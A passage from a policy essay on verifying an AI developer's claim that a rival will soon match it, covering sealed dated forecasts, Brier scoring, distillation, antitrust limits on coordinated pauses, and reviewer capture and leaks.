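Larkfield should not be penalized merely because Tarn fails to release its model. One in five predictions made with 80 percent confidence should turn out wrong. The offence would be telling the public 80 percent when the sealed file records 50, inventing the customer's report, or hiding a report that contradicted it. The file would give investigators the evidence to prove any of these.

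Existing law covers only part of the problem. California's ban on misleading statements may not apply to a claim about a rival's progress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possibly deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and executives' testimony. But the FTC would have to show that the claim about Tarn mattered to consumers, who may not care why the model came out in April. Investors might care more, so securities law could help with developers that sell shares to the public. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, filed confidentially to go public in the summer of 2026.

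Legislators could close the gap by extending the California ban to claims about competitors that a developer uses to justify a release. Larkfield could also agree by contract to a penalty, such as returning executives' bonuses or giving the reviewer power to delay its next model. The threat of a delay may deter Larkfield more than a fine would, since it broke its testing schedule to release early.

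### Scoring repeated predictions

One failed prediction says little about Larkfield's honesty or skill, but a series can reveal more. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared error of the predictions, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Larkfield makes four predictions about rivals:

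| Predicted probability | Outcome | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | No (0) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | Yes (1) | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | No (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The squared errors add up to 1.10, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.275. Someone with no information who always predicted 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 each time, and so a score of 0.25. On this record, Larkfield's predictions were slightly less accurate than that, even though it had confidential information.

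Four predictions are too few to support that conclusion, though. If the event with a predicted probability of 0.8 had happened, Larkfield's score would have been 0.125, which looks good. Even if Larkfield's probabilities were exactly right and the four events were independent, it would score worse than 0.25 about 20 percent of the time through bad luck. Uninformative predictions could also score well by luck. If each event had an even chance of happening whatever Larkfield predicted, it would score better than 0.25 about 31 percent of the time.

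With forty predictions in the same proportions, a developer whose probabilities were right would score worse than 0.25 only about 1 percent of the time. At four predictions a year, Larkfield would need ten years to make that many. It would need even more predictions if several concerned the same rival, because their errors would tend to be correlated. By combining predictions from many developers, a regulator might learn sooner whether claims that a rival is close usually come true. Ten companies could produce forty predictions in a year, even if the combined results revealed little about Larkfield.

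The Brier score encourages honesty, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. But Larkfield could improve its average by adding easy predictions, so the reviewer should approve the questions. Even an excellent score would not show that it was safe to release a model before the tests were finished, because the score measures only how well Larkfield understands its rivals.

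### Predictions that change what rivals do

Tarn will react to Larkfield's release. It may rush out its own model to keep its customers. It may also catch up sooner by training on the answers Larkfield's model gives, a technique called distillation. Larkfield's prediction could then come true because of the release it was supposed to justify.

Larkfield should therefore make separate predictions for releasing in April and for waiting until June. Suppose it thinks Tarn has an 80 percent chance of matching it by June 1 if it releases, but only a 40 percent chance if it waits. The 40 percent matters more, because the argument for releasing early is that Tarn will have a comparable model even if Larkfield waits. Larkfield's case would be much weaker than its public figure of 80 percent suggests. The opposing reviewer should press this point, and the public summary should include both numbers.

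Once Larkfield releases the model, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had waited, so nobody can score the prediction about waiting. The best substitute is to check Tarn's own record. If Tarn also kept dated files, a reviewer could later see whether, on March 1, it was already planning a May release.

### What antitrust law allows

Larkfield can, and for legal reasons should, take all eight steps without contacting Tarn. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a company acting alone makes no such agreement.

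Asking Tarn when its model will be ready would be the simplest way to check the prediction, but also one of the riskiest. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information about threats, which officials have long tolerated, from discussing capabilities and release dates, which comes closer to coordinating how companies compete. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may explain why joint safety work does not extend to unreleased systems. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they tested only public ones.

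A reviewer who works at both companies might know that Tarn's training run had failed, but telling Larkfield would pass one competitor's plans to another. Recent cases about pricing software suggest how courts might view this. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) says that two federal appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. A careful reviewer would therefore keep the companies' files separate and might have to stay silent about a claim they knew to be false. Congress could solve this by letting the reviewer tell a federal agency in confidence. Without such a law, the reviewer could compare the two files after June 1, when the information has lost most of its competitive value.

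If each company is rushing because it fears the other, both might prefer to delay together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead sees little antitrust concern if each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure. A binding agreement is far riskier, he warns, because courts might treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which they usually condemn without considering the justification. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test could still stop another's work. He adds that the terms that would make a pause effective, such as notification and penalties, would help to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

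Safety may be a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. But David Lawrence, a former Justice Department antitrust official quoted by Clubic, argues that in AI, agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow down, so courts may soon have to consider the issue.

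Officials are reluctant to grant an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from new ones. *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed a formal exemption but many wanted official guidance. A company can currently ask an agency to review its plan, but Just Security reports that this often takes months, and Tarn might release its model before the review is finished.

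A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address certain severe AI risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The Just Security article favours the bill, which its authors' institute helped to shape. The bill might protect Larkfield and Tarn if they agreed to finish their tests, but it would not make Larkfield's claim about Tarn easier to verify.

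Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. This argument also applies to the eight steps. If developers agreed not to release models until reviewers had finished, they might appear to be restricting output. A statute could impose the same wait on each developer without any agreement between them.

### Capture, leaks and delay

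Reviewers may go easy on companies that pay them, give them access or might hire them. Experts in this small field change jobs often. According to the author notes in the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote on California's AI law, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the state office that receives developers' safety reports. These moves don't show that anyone's judgment was biased, but they make it hard to find reviewers with no ties to the companies. Several people who wrote the main auditing proposal also have an interest, because they work for organisations that could carry out the audits.

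Brundage and colleagues would require reviewers to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and at the higher levels someone other than the company would pay. These rules would help, but the opening date may be a better safeguard, because a reviewer who approved Larkfield's claim would know that other experts could read the same evidence a year later.

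More readers also mean more chances of a leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising their work, keeping them away from unrelated projects and limiting what they can take out of the building. Larkfield can reduce the risk further by withholding its model's design, which readers don't need in order to check a claim about Tarn. Some risk would remain, but most of the information in the file would lose its value within months.

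Delay is the strongest practical objection. If Larkfield is right, a month of review uses up a third of its lead. Directors may also worry about their duties to shareholders, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists among the legal risks of agreeing to slow down. Larkfield can save time by signing contracts with its reviewers long before any dispute. It can also begin with a limited release. Just Security notes that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. If the reviewers have not finished by April 1, Larkfield could release the model more widely with a notice saying so. It should never skip the dated statement, just as a president has to make a written record of a covert action when he approves it, even in an emergency.

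### Which mechanisms transfer

The dated statement, the copy held outside the company and the set date for opening it transfer best, because they require little technical expertise and commercial secrets lose their value faster than most state secrets. Comparing the public summary with the original also transfers well if the reviewer can publish the result. An opposing reviewer is useful but, like a special advocate, cannot consult the party most likely to know the truth. Recorded dissent transfers poorly unless the law protects the employees who dissent, because they have no separate department to support them. A penalty for giving a false reason needs the most new law, because officials who misled the public about Iraq faced no penalty that legislators could copy.

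All of this depends on Larkfield's cooperation, whereas an intelligence committee can issue a subpoena and Congress can refuse to fund an agency. If a legislature could pass only one requirement, it should choose the dated statement with a copy held outside the company. It would cost little, and without it later investigators might have no reliable record of what Larkfield knew about Tarn when it released the model.
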